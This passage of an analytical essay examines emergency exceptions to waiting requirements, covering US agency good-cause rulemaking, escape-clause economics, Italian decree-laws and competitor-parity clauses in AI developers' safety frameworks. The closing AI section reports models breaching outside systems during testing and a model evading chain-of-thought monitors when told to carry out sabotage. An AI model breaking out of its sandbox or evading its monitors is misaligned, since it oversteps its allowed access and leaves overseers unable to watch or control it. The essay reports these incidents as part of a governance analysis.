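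The 31 revised rules show that comments can improve a rule after it takes effect, as long as somebody at the agency has a reason to read them. But agencies may be more likely to finalize the rules they already want to change, so 60 percent of the neglected rules would not necessarily have changed if the agencies had gone back to them.

GAO recommended in 2012 that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees rulemaking, encourage agencies to respond to comments on major rules issued without prior comment. The office replied that agencies should decide case by case and that it had seen no compelling evidence for general guidance. It has since agreed that agencies should respond, but it plans no further updates. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

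### Why the three studies do not show a trend

Across the studies, the share of major rules on which agencies skipped prior comment seems to have risen from 18 percent in 1997 to 35 percent in the following decade, then fallen to 11 percent more recently.

| | GAO, 1998 | GAO, 2012 | GAO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1997 | 2003–2010 | January 2013–January 2025 |
| Rules counted | All final actions, mostly by sample | All final rules, mostly by sample | Major interim and direct final rules only |
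| Major rules without a prior proposal | 11 of 61 (18%) | About 35% | 128 of 1,177 (11%) |
| Wider population | About 51% of all final actions | About 44% of nonmajor rules | Not counted |
| Share of rules without a proposal that cited good cause | About 59% | About 77% of major, 61% of nonmajor | 71% of interim rules |

Most of the apparent fall from 35 to 11 percent probably comes from a change in what the analysts counted. In 2012 they included every rule issued without a proposal, under any of the 109 labels agencies had used. Interim rules made up only 47 percent of the major rules issued without a proposal. Many of the others were plain final rules or notices, such as the notice of what Medicare patients would pay towards their care. The 2026 study leaves these out. The 2012 figure also includes rules where the agency skipped the proposal for only one part.

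Some of the definitions conflict. The EPA used to publish a direct final rule and a matching proposal on the same day, in case anyone objected, and in 1998 GAO counted those rules as having a proposal. All 12 direct final rules in the 2026 study also came with a same-day proposal, but GAO counted them as lacking a *prior* one. GAO also changed its test for good cause. In 2012 it counted a claim only if the agency cited or quoted the exception, while in 2026 it also counted rules that it read as relying on the exception.

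A more encouraging comparison by GAO has the same problem, so it can't show whether agencies have improved. GAO describes the share of rules with an invitation to comment as rising from 63 percent in the 2012 study to 99 percent in 2026. The 99 percent covers only interim final rules, and a rule is called interim mostly because the agency asks for comments after issuing it. The 63 percent covers all rules issued without a proposal, including those whose content Congress had dictated.

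A fairer comparison uses interim rules alone. They made up about 14 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010, with a low of 8 percent in 2007 and a high of 22 percent in 2010, according to an appendix to the 2012 study. In the 2026 study they made up about 10 percent, or about 5 percent without the pandemic rules. The comparison is still imperfect because the older figure includes some interim rules that did have a proposal. Agencies might also have moved to other labels, which the 2026 study would have missed. Still, there is no sign of growth in these figures.

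For rules of all sizes, rough comparisons go back to 1987. GAO cites a 1989 study by Juan Lavilla, which found that agencies claimed good cause in about a quarter of the 2,190 regulatory actions they published over six months in 1987. For 1997, the estimate was about 1,400 of 4,658 final actions, or 30 percent. Multiplying the percentages in the 2012 study (44 percent of nonmajor rules lacked a proposal, and 61 percent of those cited good cause) gives about 27 percent for 2003 to 2010. These estimates have margins of error of several points and use different methods, and GAO warned against reading too much into its comparison with Lavilla's study. Even so, if the exception had been steadily displacing the comment requirement, the share should have risen more over two decades.

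### What agencies use the exception for

Counting the rules issued without prior comment gives a corrected address the same weight as a ban on a toxic chemical. Most of the final actions that agencies took without a proposal in 1997 concerned routine or minor matters. For instance, the Coast Guard set up a safety zone for a fireworks display on the Columbia River, and the immigration service added the Missouri Botanical Garden to a list of research institutions.

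Many major rules issued without prior comment were not responses to emergencies. Agencies cited good cause for 92 of the 123 such rules in the 2012 study. GAO grouped the agencies' explanations, with some rules in more than one group. In 36 cases the agency pointed to a deadline set by law, in 31 a law had prescribed the rule's content, and in only 19 was the agency responding to an emergency. About 70 percent of the 123 rules involved paying out federal money, such as disaster aid or health care reimbursements, so skipping comment got the money to people sooner. Much of the pressure to skip comment therefore came from Congress, which wanted programs running by dates that left little or no time to consult anyone.

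Lin (2016), in *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation*, searched the Federal Register for rules from 1994 to 2014 in which the EPA cited the good cause clause, and found 874 uses, or about 41 a year. In 543 cases the EPA changed nothing of substance, only updating an address, fixing a citation or moving a date. In another 138, a statute, a court or some other circumstance had left it no choice. Most of the rest were corrections and clarifications of earlier rules (116) or decisions about the states' part in air and water programs (42).

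Only 16 uses, fewer than one a year, produced a rule that Lin considered significant. In 1999, for example, the EPA banned certain refrigerants after new data showed that they were toxic. In 2010, the EPA and the Coast Guard suspended some requirements for oil facilities and vessels to help with the cleanup of the Deepwater Horizon spill. The 16 also include the penalties for diesel engines that the D.C. Circuit struck down in *Mack Trucks*. Lin concluded that the EPA had shown restraint and should even use the exception more often to keep up with fast-moving technologies.

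The finding of restraint is persuasive for the EPA, with a few reservations. Lin's categories depend on how the agency explained itself, and an agency's "correction" can matter a lot to other people, such as the companies that challenged the find-and-replace rule on PCBs. The date changes that Lin classed as nonsubstantive include eight rules that incoming administrations used to postpone their predecessors' regulations. Lin called these eight rules potentially the most questionable in their category.

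The larger reservation is that the EPA is not a typical agency. GAO found that the EPA published proposals for all 30 major rules it issued from 2003 to 2010, while the Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture accounted for about 62 percent of the major rules issued without one. Lin suspects that the EPA is careful because industry and Congress watch it closely. If so, its record is weak evidence about agencies that attract less attention.

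Lin was responding in part to Babette Boliek, another law professor, who had counted good cause claims across the government. Boliek found that claims rose sharply between 1999 and 2001, after which agencies claimed good cause in about 10 percent of rulemakings, and called the trend "troubling". Lin answered that more frequent use does not prove overuse. The 10 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 27 percent that follows from the 2012 study. Searches for particular words or citations will miss claims that agencies phrased differently, which may explain some of the gap. Part of the rise may also reflect a change in how agencies cited the clause.

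### Signs of erosion

The record up to January 2025 is fairly clear evidence against one way the exception could erode the rule, a ratchet in which each emergency leaves agencies skipping comment more often than they did before it. Agencies skipped comment less often after the pandemic, and there had been a similar but smaller decline a decade earlier. According to GAO, the share of major rules for which agencies skipped the proposal rose from 26 percent in 2008 to 40 percent in 2009, then fell to 34 percent in 2010 and 28 percent in 2011.

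The number of major rules issued without a proposal falls when Congress stops passing laws that require or allow agencies to skip one, so the decline does not show that agencies restrained themselves. In 2009, 13 of the 34 major rules issued without a proposal cited such a law, and nine of those cited the 2008 farm bill. Fear of losing in court may also have contributed to the decline. Whatever the cause, the emergencies did not permanently raise the number.

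The evidence is worse on whether individual rules outlast their emergencies. Even if an agency uses the exception no more often than it used to, it can still accumulate rules that it has never reconsidered in light of public comments. The 64 interim rules without a final version are the best evidence of this, though nobody can say how many such rules have accumulated without knowing how many of the 64 still bind anyone. The failure to finish interim rules seems to be long-standing, and there is no good evidence that the pandemic made it worse. By June 2012, agencies had finalized 29 of the 56 major interim rules in the 2012 study, or 52 percent, compared with 45 percent in the 2026 study. The payroll loan rules could easily explain that difference.

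Agencies' reasons for skipping comment could also have become weaker even if the rate held steady. In 1998 GAO found that most agencies' explanations were clear, but some merely asserted that a proposal would delay a rule that was generally in the public interest. The D.C. Circuit has since rejected similar reasoning. None of the three studies tested whether courts would accept agencies' claims, so they don't show whether weak explanations have become more or less common.

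The 2026 count also stops on the day President Trump returned to office, just before the 2025 directives that told agencies to use good cause for repeals. GAO wrote that the effect of those directives on longer-term trends is "not yet known". Repeating the same count in a few years might not show that effect. An agency that repeals a regulation without comment can publish the repeal as a final rule, and many of the regulations it repeals will be too small to count as major. A study limited to major interim and direct final rules would miss both kinds of repeal.

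## How exceptions wear down a rule

An exception erodes a waiting requirement if a growing share of decisions escapes the wait without a matching rise in real emergencies. It also does so if temporary measures become permanent, even when the number of claims stays the same. A large number of claims alone doesn't show erosion. The surge in US rules issued without prior comment during the pandemic subsided afterwards, as heavy but justified use would. The interim rules that agencies never finalized look more like erosion.

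A rule can also be abused at a steady rate without eroding. If a government falsely claims urgency for a tenth of its measures every year for thirty years, the waiting requirement is weak, but it isn't getting weaker. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs counts over many years and some measure of how many emergencies really happened. That measure is hard to find because most records include only the claims.

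### How it happens

Most erosion starts when the party claiming an exception also decides whether it qualifies. Even an official acting in good faith tends to find delay intolerable when convinced that a measure will do good, because every month of waiting looks like a month of harm.

Delay makes matters worse because an agency's false claim that it lacks time for comments can become true as the deadline approaches. An observer who looks only at the day of the claim will then find nothing wrong with it.

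Past claims also make later ones easier. Claimants cite the most generous ruling they can find, as the EPA did in the diesel engine case, and drafters copy the wording that worked last time. Claims that an official considered and dropped leave nothing to cite or copy, so the visible precedents lean towards allowing exceptions.

By the time an interim measure is due to lapse, people have hired staff, signed contracts or paid taxes under it. Even if the original emergency is over, letting the measure lapse would now cause disruption, and avoiding that disruption becomes the new reason to renew it urgently.

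Finally, drafters may claim an exception in every text as a precaution, since adding a sentence takes almost no effort and a court could strike down the whole measure without it. Such claims, like the needless ones in the payroll loan rules, may be harmless individually, but if every text declares an emergency, readers can no longer tell from the declaration whether there is one.

### A hundred decisions

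Some false claims of emergency are tolerable. Suppose, for example, that an agency makes 100 decisions, of which 5 are real emergencies. Waiting does 10 units of harm in an emergency and none otherwise. Skipping the wait does 2 units of harm when there is no emergency and none when there is.

| Arrangement | Emergencies that have to wait | False claims that succeed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
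| No exception | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Free exception that everybody claims | 0 | 95 | 190 |
| Policed exception | 0 | 10 | 20, plus the cost of policing |

A free exception does nearly four times as much harm as having none, even though each false claim does only a fifth as much harm as a delayed emergency, because ordinary decisions far outnumber emergencies. The policed exception is the best of the three as long as policing adds less than 30 to the total harm.

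In the policed arrangement, the exception is still worth having even though two thirds of the successful claims (10 of 15) are false. Leaving aside the burden of policing, having the exception and having none would be equally good at 25 false claims, when five claims in six are false. So showing that most claims are unjustified isn't enough to show that the exception does more harm than good. But if the procedure is so strict that three of the five real emergencies have to wait, the loss rises from 20 to 50, which cancels the exception's whole benefit.

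The numbers are invented, and a different ratio of emergencies to ordinary decisions would change the result. The remaining problem is how to stop 85 of the 95 false claims without stopping the real ones. Economists have studied two solutions, charging for the exception and checking the claim.

### Charging for the exception

In 1992, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann published a model of emergency exceptions in monetary policy. A government is tempted to create surprise inflation to raise employment, but workers and firms expect this and build it into wages, so inflation rises and employment doesn't. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but that banker will do too little in a severe recession.

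In Lohmann's model, the government can dismiss or overrule the central banker, but it takes a loss if it does. For ordinary shocks, the loss outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker's policy stands. In an extreme shock, the benefit would be greater than the loss. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough that the government no longer gains by overruling, so the government never uses its exception. As Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, the bank therefore responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones.

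This works only if the penalty for breaking the commitment is real, and a government that created a central bank by law can usually change the law. Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the penalty comes from an audience able to punish a broken commitment. The ideal audience would also excuse a justified departure, but no single group does both well. Voters can remove a government, but few of them will follow a technical excuse, and the specialists who can judge one have few votes. Lohmann's favorite example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which announced a money supply target every year from 1973, regularly missed it, and explained itself to experts without losing its reputation. This suggests that the explanations helped, but a bank with a good record on inflation might have kept its reputation whatever it told the experts.

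Trade agreements explicitly require countries to give something up when they use an exception. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a country could temporarily protect an industry that imports were seriously injuring, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask how much a country should have to give up.

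In their model, two identical countries trade one good. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and its own firm's profits, but the weight it gives to profits changes unpredictably each period with the firm's political influence. Each government gains in the short run by raising tariffs while the other keeps its tariffs low, but both lose if both raise them. Let *B* be a government's gain from raising tariffs in the current period, *k* the penalty for using the escape clause, and *K* the largest penalty a government would accept to stay in the agreement instead of leaving for good.

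- If *k* is no higher than *K*, a government keeps its tariffs low whenever *B* is less than *k*. When *B* is larger, it escapes, pays *k*, and returns to the agreement in the next period.
- If *k* is higher than *K*, nobody uses the clause. The agreement holds until a shock makes *B* larger than *k*, and then it collapses.

If the penalty for using the escape clause is very low, the agreement survives but has little effect, because governments use the clause all the time. If the penalty is very high, the clause might as well not exist, and sooner or later a shock will be large enough to end the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner show that the two countries would choose a penalty between these extremes, and they argue that the clause also makes the agreement easier to sign. They assume that everyone can see whether a government has accepted the penalty and that its partners will end cooperation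 if it hasn't, so no court has to enforce it.

The trade record fits the prediction that exceptions get more use when they are easier to invoke. Countries invoked GATT's escape clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the antidumping clause, which allows duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices and requires no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Governments also avoided the escape clause by pressing exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, members banned those limits. They also suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years of a measure taken under the escape clause, because the clause's demanding terms had driven governments to the alternatives.

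The burden of using each exception is probably not the whole explanation. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, whose counts of US cases Rosendorff and Milner use, think firms preferred antidumping complaints because they were more likely to win them. Rosendorff and Milner reply that firms were more likely to win because antidumping remedies were less burdensome for the government. Either way, anyone who makes one exception harder to use should look at what else the claimant could use. For example, an agency that finds the good cause exception too demanding may call its rule a policy statement.

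A deeper difficulty in applying this result to waiting requirements is that a price measures how badly the claimant wants to escape. Suppose that in the 100 decisions the agency itself gains 10 by skipping the wait in an emergency and 1 otherwise. Any price between 1 and 10 will then sort the claims perfectly. But if a powerful industry is pressing for a rule, the agency may gain 8 by skipping the wait with no emergency, and a price of 5 won't stop it. This problem doesn't arise in Rosendorff and Milner's model, where the clause exists to keep a government under political pressure from abandoning the treaty. A comment period, however, protects outsiders, so an agency's eagerness to avoid them is a poor reason to let it skip the wait.

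A penalty for using an exception can also make a commitment more fragile. According to Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, a system that penalizes politicians for devaluing may raise welfare, but it can also lead to outcomes far worse than a permanently fixed exchange rate. If people expect the government to devalue, they may demand higher wages in advance, which makes the existing exchange rate harder to defend and helps create the emergency that triggers the exception.

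### Checking the claim

The alternative is to find out whether the emergency is real. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who limits an agent's spending. The agent knows better than the principal how much spending is needed but always wants somewhat more than the principal would. The principal can't use payments to influence the agent, but can pay for an audit that reveals how much is needed.

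If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any level of spending up to the threshold without giving reasons. An agent who needs substantially more can ask for an audit and gets the level it justifies. Under a similar rule for waiting periods, an agency might shorten a 60-day comment period to 45 days without outside review, but for anything shorter, an outsider would have to confirm the emergency and decide how much time it leaves for comment.

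Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap audits are. Auditing the large requests also keeps agents with modest needs from exaggerating, even though they are never audited, because an audit would expose them. In the 100 decisions, perfect checking would leave only the five real emergencies to audit. Allowing the exception would then be better than having none, as long as each audit cost less than 10.

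When audits are more expensive, the principal may do better by auditing only middling requests and letting the largest through unchecked. To stop middling agents from posing as desperate ones, the principal must make the unchecked agents spend so far above the right level that a middling agent would prefer an audit. This overspending is wasteful, and a principal who can revise the limits afterwards will be tempted to correct it. Halac and Yared show that if the principal can't resist, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

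The result depends on some generous assumptions. The model's audits are never wrong, but real reviewers may lack the facts to judge an emergency, as in *Sorenson*. The model also requires a principal separate from the agent. Courts and Congress can fill that role for a US agency, but an AI developer with a voluntary framework has no obvious principal.

### Italian decree-laws

Italy's constitution contains an urgency exception with an apparently strict limit. In extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, the government can issue a decree that immediately has the force of law. Parliament then has 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law. If it doesn't, the decree loses its effect retroactively, from the day it was issued.

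Italian governments got around the limit by reissuing the same decree on the day it lapsed or the day after. *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia* (Simoncini, 2006) gives the average monthly number of decree-laws in each legislature, with and without these reissues.

| Legislature | All decree-laws a month | New decree-laws a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1953–58 | 1 | 1 |
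| 1958–63 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1963–68 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1968–72 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1972–76 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1976–79 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1979–83 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 1983–87 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 1987–92 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 1992–94 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1994–96 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 1996, before the court's judgment | 34 | 4 |
| 1996–2001, after the judgment | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2001–06 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

By 1996, nearly nine in ten decrees were copies of earlier ones. Governments reissued a decree on medicines 14 times, one on the immunity of members of parliament 15 times, and one on GEPI, a state holding company, 22 times. Repeated reissuing kept some of these 60-day measures in force for more than three years.

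Each reissued decree brought Parliament another conversion bill, and these bills took up so much time that Parliament converted fewer decrees, which left more to reissue. The backlog also slowed ordinary legislation, which gave ministers a better reason to use decrees for ordinary proposals. This is a form of urgency through delay in which the exception itself causes the delay.

Parliament, whose power the government was taking, mostly accepted this. If one chamber amended a decree but the other ran out of time, the government often included the amendment when it reissued the decree. Members of parliament got a say in the text without passing a law. The resistance came from ordinary judges, who could not easily apply rules that might lapse retroactively. In little more than a year they sent over 120 challenges to the Constitutional Court.

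The Court answered in October 1996 with judgment 360, which struck down a provision on waste recovery because the government had reissued it with the same content and no new grounds of necessity and urgency. At the time 71 decree-laws were in force, and the Court acknowledged that its ruling would cause practical difficulties. It held that Parliament could cure the defect by converting a reissued decree or passing a law that preserved its effects. Legal scholars complained that this was too lenient on the government. Simoncini thinks the Court accepted the compromise because it wanted politicians to obey.

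After about four months of legislative confusion, Italy's reissuing of decree-laws nearly stopped. In August 1999 Parliament converted the last decree-law still in force, briefly leaving the country with none for the first time since the late 1950s.

After the judgment, governments kept issuing close to four new decrees a month, the rate reached by the late 1970s, up from about one a month in the 1950s and 1960s. Simoncini observes that the rate hardly changed with the party in power or with circumstances. Real emergencies ought to cluster, so a steady four a month suggests that governments were using decrees for ordinary business. About a third of government bills in Parliament were conversions of decree-laws. A decree took effect before Parliament voted on it and guaranteed a vote within 60 days, advantages a minister could want for any bill.

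The judgment therefore stopped temporary measures from becoming permanent by repetition, but it did little about weak claims of urgency the first time round. The Court could rarely act within a decree's 60-day life, and after that Parliament's conversion would cure the defect. (In 2007 it took a further step and struck down a converted provision because the urgency was plainly missing.)

Later figures suggest that the rate is not fixed. Servizio Studi del Senato's *Decreti-legge e conversione* (2023), a note by the Senate's research office, lists the decree-laws in each legislature since 2001. Dividing by the length of each legislature gives about 2 a month from 2006 to 2013, 1.7 from 2013 to 2018, and 2.7 from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. The current legislature, which began in October 2022, had produced almost 140 by September 2026, or about 3 a month, according to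 Zazoom's *Riforme leggi e fiducie Macro-numeri di 4 anni di legislatura* (2026). The rate can therefore fall by half and rise again. A count of decrees also doesn't measure how much is in them. A 1988 law requires each decree to have specific and uniform content, but Simoncini describes the decree-law of the 2000s as an open container.

Decrees still account for much of what Parliament passes. In 2025, 32 of Italy's 104 new laws converted decree-laws, as did 16 of the 62 passed in 2026 up to July 13, according to the lower house's tally, *Riepilogo annuale leggi per iniziativa* (Camera dei deputati, 2026). Instead of reissuing a decree-law, governments have also taken the milder step of repealing it and merging it into another measure, which Parliament votes on. Giorgia Meloni's government did this with seven decree-laws in its first two years, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

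The most worrying change is in Parliament's review of decrees after they are issued. Both chambers must approve the same text within 60 days, so a bill goes back to the first chamber for a third reading only if the second amends it. From 2001 to 2006, 48 of the 193 decrees that Parliament converted had a third reading. From 2018 to 2022 it was 5 of 105, and in the current legislature, up to December 2023, none of 37. Over the same years the first chamber's average time rose from 27 days to 42, while the second chamber's fell from 20 to 10. The 60-day limit is unchanged, but the second chamber now has little chance to amend a bill, because sending it back so close to the deadline could cause the decree to lapse.

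### Emergency clauses in US states

Many US states let voters petition for a referendum on a new law before it takes effect. To leave time for gathering signatures, these states delay ordinary laws. In Oregon and Washington, the delay generally lasts until 90 days after the legislative session ends. State constitutions exempt laws needed for the immediate preservation of the public peace, health or safety. Legislators invoke the exemption by adding an emergency clause to a bill, which then takes effect at once and cannot be challenged by referendum.

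The emergency clause lets a law take effect sooner and protects it from a referendum. Speed is valuable mainly in an emergency, but protection from a referendum is most valuable when a law is unpopular, whether or not it is urgent. That protection gives legislators who expect to lose a popular vote a further motive to declare an emergency.

Whether they can act on that motive depends on who judges the claim. In *Kadderly v. Portland* (1903), Oregon's supreme court held that the legislature's finding of an emergency was final. That is close to the free exception in the 100 decisions, since a majority that can pass a bill can also exempt it by declaring an emergency. Washington's supreme court, however, refused to treat the legislature's declaration as conclusive in *State ex rel. Brislawn v. Meath* (1915).

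In California, an urgency law needs a two-thirds vote in each house instead of a simple majority, and the bill must state the facts that make it necessary. These requirements make it harder for a narrow majority to use the clause to prevent a referendum, which is the abuse most worth preventing. But the vote shows how many legislators want the law now, which is weak evidence of whether the public can wait. Two thirds of a legislature may belong to the same party or agree on a bill that could easily wait, while a real emergency may divide them.

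## Clauses that let AI developers respond to riskier rivals

A developer that puts a competitor-parity clause in its safety framework usually also decides whether a rival has triggered it, much as Oregon's legislature had the final say on whether its own laws were urgent. The drafters of these clauses saw the danger, and most of them imposed a duty on developers that invoke the clause, such as making a public admission. These duties vary widely, and some frameworks now let a rival's conduct affect a decision without imposing any.

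### The first escape clauses

Clauses that let developers respond to riskier rivals are about as old as AI safety frameworks. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing such frameworks, under the name "responsible scaling policies". In METR's 2023 proposal, a developer would promise to stop scaling (training ever more capable models) if its protections fell behind what its models could do. METR included an escape clause to address the objection that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. A developer in that position could keep scaling, but only if it said openly that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

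Admitting that its own work is unsafe is much harder for a company than admitting that it has used an exception, which it can present as a technical adjustment. Calling its work unsafe gives customers, employees and legislators a reason to act against it. The requirement therefore discourages use of the exception, and how strongly it does so depends on the public's reaction. It also leaves the safety standard unchanged, because the developer admits to falling short of the standard instead of redefining it. But few companies would willingly make such a statement about a product they were selling, so a developer under pressure would look for an alternative.

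Anthropic's first policy, which took effect in September 2023, had an exception only for extreme emergencies. Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it created an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as it could.

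The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a clause that covered commercial rivals. It allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

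This clause was much easier to satisfy than the one it replaced. It required a serious danger rather than an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could invoke it even if a rival was only on track to pass the threshold, and did not specify how sure it had to be of that forecast. It would also lobby governments afterwards instead of consulting them beforehand.

The stated reason also assumes that the rival's conduct would make any increase in risk from Anthropic small. Anthropic did not have to prove this, and it would often be wrong. Suppose a rival with a few thousand users releases a model that can help make a biological weapon, and Anthropic then offers the same capability to many millions of people with weaker protections. Anthropic's share of the total risk could easily be larger than the rival's. The clause also set no minimum level of protection, so nothing in it stopped Anthropic from dropping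 to the rival's level or below.

Anthropic's clause stayed fairly close to METR's idea on disclosure, because it would have required Anthropic to admit that its own systems contributed to a dangerous situation. But Anthropic could have made that admission about the whole industry at once, which is more comfortable than singling out its own product. The promise to lobby, which has no counterpart in OpenAI's clause, was the only part of Anthropic's clause aimed at ending the situation that had triggered the exception.

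### What triggers OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, as section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. The section is titled "Marginal risk", which means the risk that a developer's own system adds to the risk from other systems. OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in one of the framework's areas of danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier AI developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area, without safeguards comparable to "the ones we have committed to".

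Unlike Anthropic's clause, OpenAI's requires an event that has already occurred, so OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards just because it expects a rival to act recklessly. This rules out the easiest kind of false claim, since a developer can nearly always find some reason to fear what its competitors might do.

However, the clause in OpenAI's framework can also apply when a rival is only developing a high-risk system. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new text, summarizes the clause more narrowly, as applying when another developer "releases" such a system. There is a good argument for the broader wording, because models can do damage before release. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations,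 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But outsiders can rarely see what a rival is developing or how it guards its training runs, so rigorous confirmation would be very hard to get before release.

The trigger also compares the rival's safeguards with what OpenAI has promised, whatever OpenAI has actually built. Suppose OpenAI has promised ten protections and finished six, and a rival releases a similar model with the same six. The rival falls short of OpenAI's commitments, so it may have triggered the clause, even though the two companies are equally well protected at that moment. (OpenAI could still not release its model with six, because another part of the clause requires it to stay ahead of the rival.)

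The word "comparable" is the hardest part to apply, partly because a rival can stop looking comparable without changing anything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival whose model refused 60 percent would have looked comparable to OpenAI's best model before Astra, but far behind Astra itself.

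Safeguards can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, Astra is harder to misuse than Sol and more likely to respect security restrictions. But it is better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it can sometimes evade those monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. Even OpenAI, which has full access to both of its models, would find it difficult to rank them on a single scale of protection. The clause gives no method for weighing a better refusal rate against worse monitoring.

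Access restrictions also make it harder to compare developers' safeguards. OpenAI counts restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. A rival might have weaker technical protections but admit only a hundred vetted customers. Whether its safeguards are comparable then depends on how well it vets those customers, which nobody outside the company is likely to know.

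Public documents will not always settle these questions. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize its safety disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, and a rival can do the same. A developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company can be wrong about how closely it is monitoring its own model, it should be cautious about claiming to have rigorously confirmed the state of a rival's.

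### The three conditions

Once it has confirmed the trigger, OpenAI must meet three conditions before lowering its requirements.

1. OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
3. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that claim.

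The first condition corrects the main flaw in Anthropic's clause by requiring OpenAI to assess whether the added risk is small, rather than infer this from the rival's behavior. But the condition is narrower than it seems, because the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A change that made an attack killing 500 people more likely would not violate the condition unless it also raised the risk of severe harm. The framework also does not quantify "meaningfully," and OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

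The second condition is much milder than METR's. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment, but it does not have to call anything unsafe, say that the overall risk has risen, name the rival or publish its evidence of what the rival did. A sentence in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) might be enough. The timing is a little unclear. OpenAI's announcement said it would "first" confirm the change, acknowledge the adjustment and assess the risk, which suggests that the public would hear beforehand. The framework lists the acknowledgement as a condition but does not set a date for it or a period for responses.

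OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Neither METR's disclosure rule nor Anthropic's second clause sets a similar limit on how far a developer may lower its safeguards. The condition works fairly well among developers that all have the same clause. Suppose they all require safeguards scoring 100 on some agreed scale, and an outsider releases a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 40. Each of them may drop towards 40 but must stop above it. None can use another's drop to go below the outsider's level, since each must stay above the developer it is responding to.

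The weakness of this condition is that the outsider sets the minimum level of safeguards. If it releases a later model with safeguards worth 10, this condition lets the others lower theirs almost to 10. Only the first condition would then limit them further, and it doesn't define "meaningfully". The minimum is also hard to apply because there isn't yet an agreed scale for safeguards. A developer that is ahead on refusals and behind on monitoring could claim to be more protective by emphasizing refusals. The duty to share validating information should help, because people outside the company could at least see which comparison OpenAI had used.

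OpenAI's clause also does not specify how long the adjustment lasts. The company may change the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", which is wider than permission to release a single model, and it does not have to restore the old level when the rival improves. The Hugging Face incident shows why this could matter. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, another developer might have argued that OpenAI was running a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. Under a clause worded like OpenAI's, that developer could have loosened its own rules in response and kept them loose even after OpenAI tightened its security and expanded its monitoring.

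### Counting rivals without invoking the clause

Under Section 4.2 of the same framework, a rival's conduct can also influence ordinary release decisions, in which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group considers the model's capabilities, the harms they could lead to, the safeguards and how well they work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this baseline by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them.

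None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies here. The group does not have to confirm anything rigorously, because it works from whatever evidence is public. OpenAI does not have to keep its safeguards above a rival's or announce that the rival's model affected the decision. If the group concludes that a level of protection is sufficient partly because similar models are already available, OpenAI has not formally lowered its requirements, so it has no adjustment to acknowledge.

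Section 4.2 can also be read more innocently. A sensible risk assessment has to account for the rest of the world, including other companies' models, which can make a new model more dangerous as well as less. For example, an attacker might use one company's model to plan an operation and another's to carry it out. One can also argue that section 4.3 would be pointless if section 4.2 already allowed the same thing, so section 4.3, as the more specific clause, should govern any actual reduction. A court would probably find that argument attractive, but no court interprets the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

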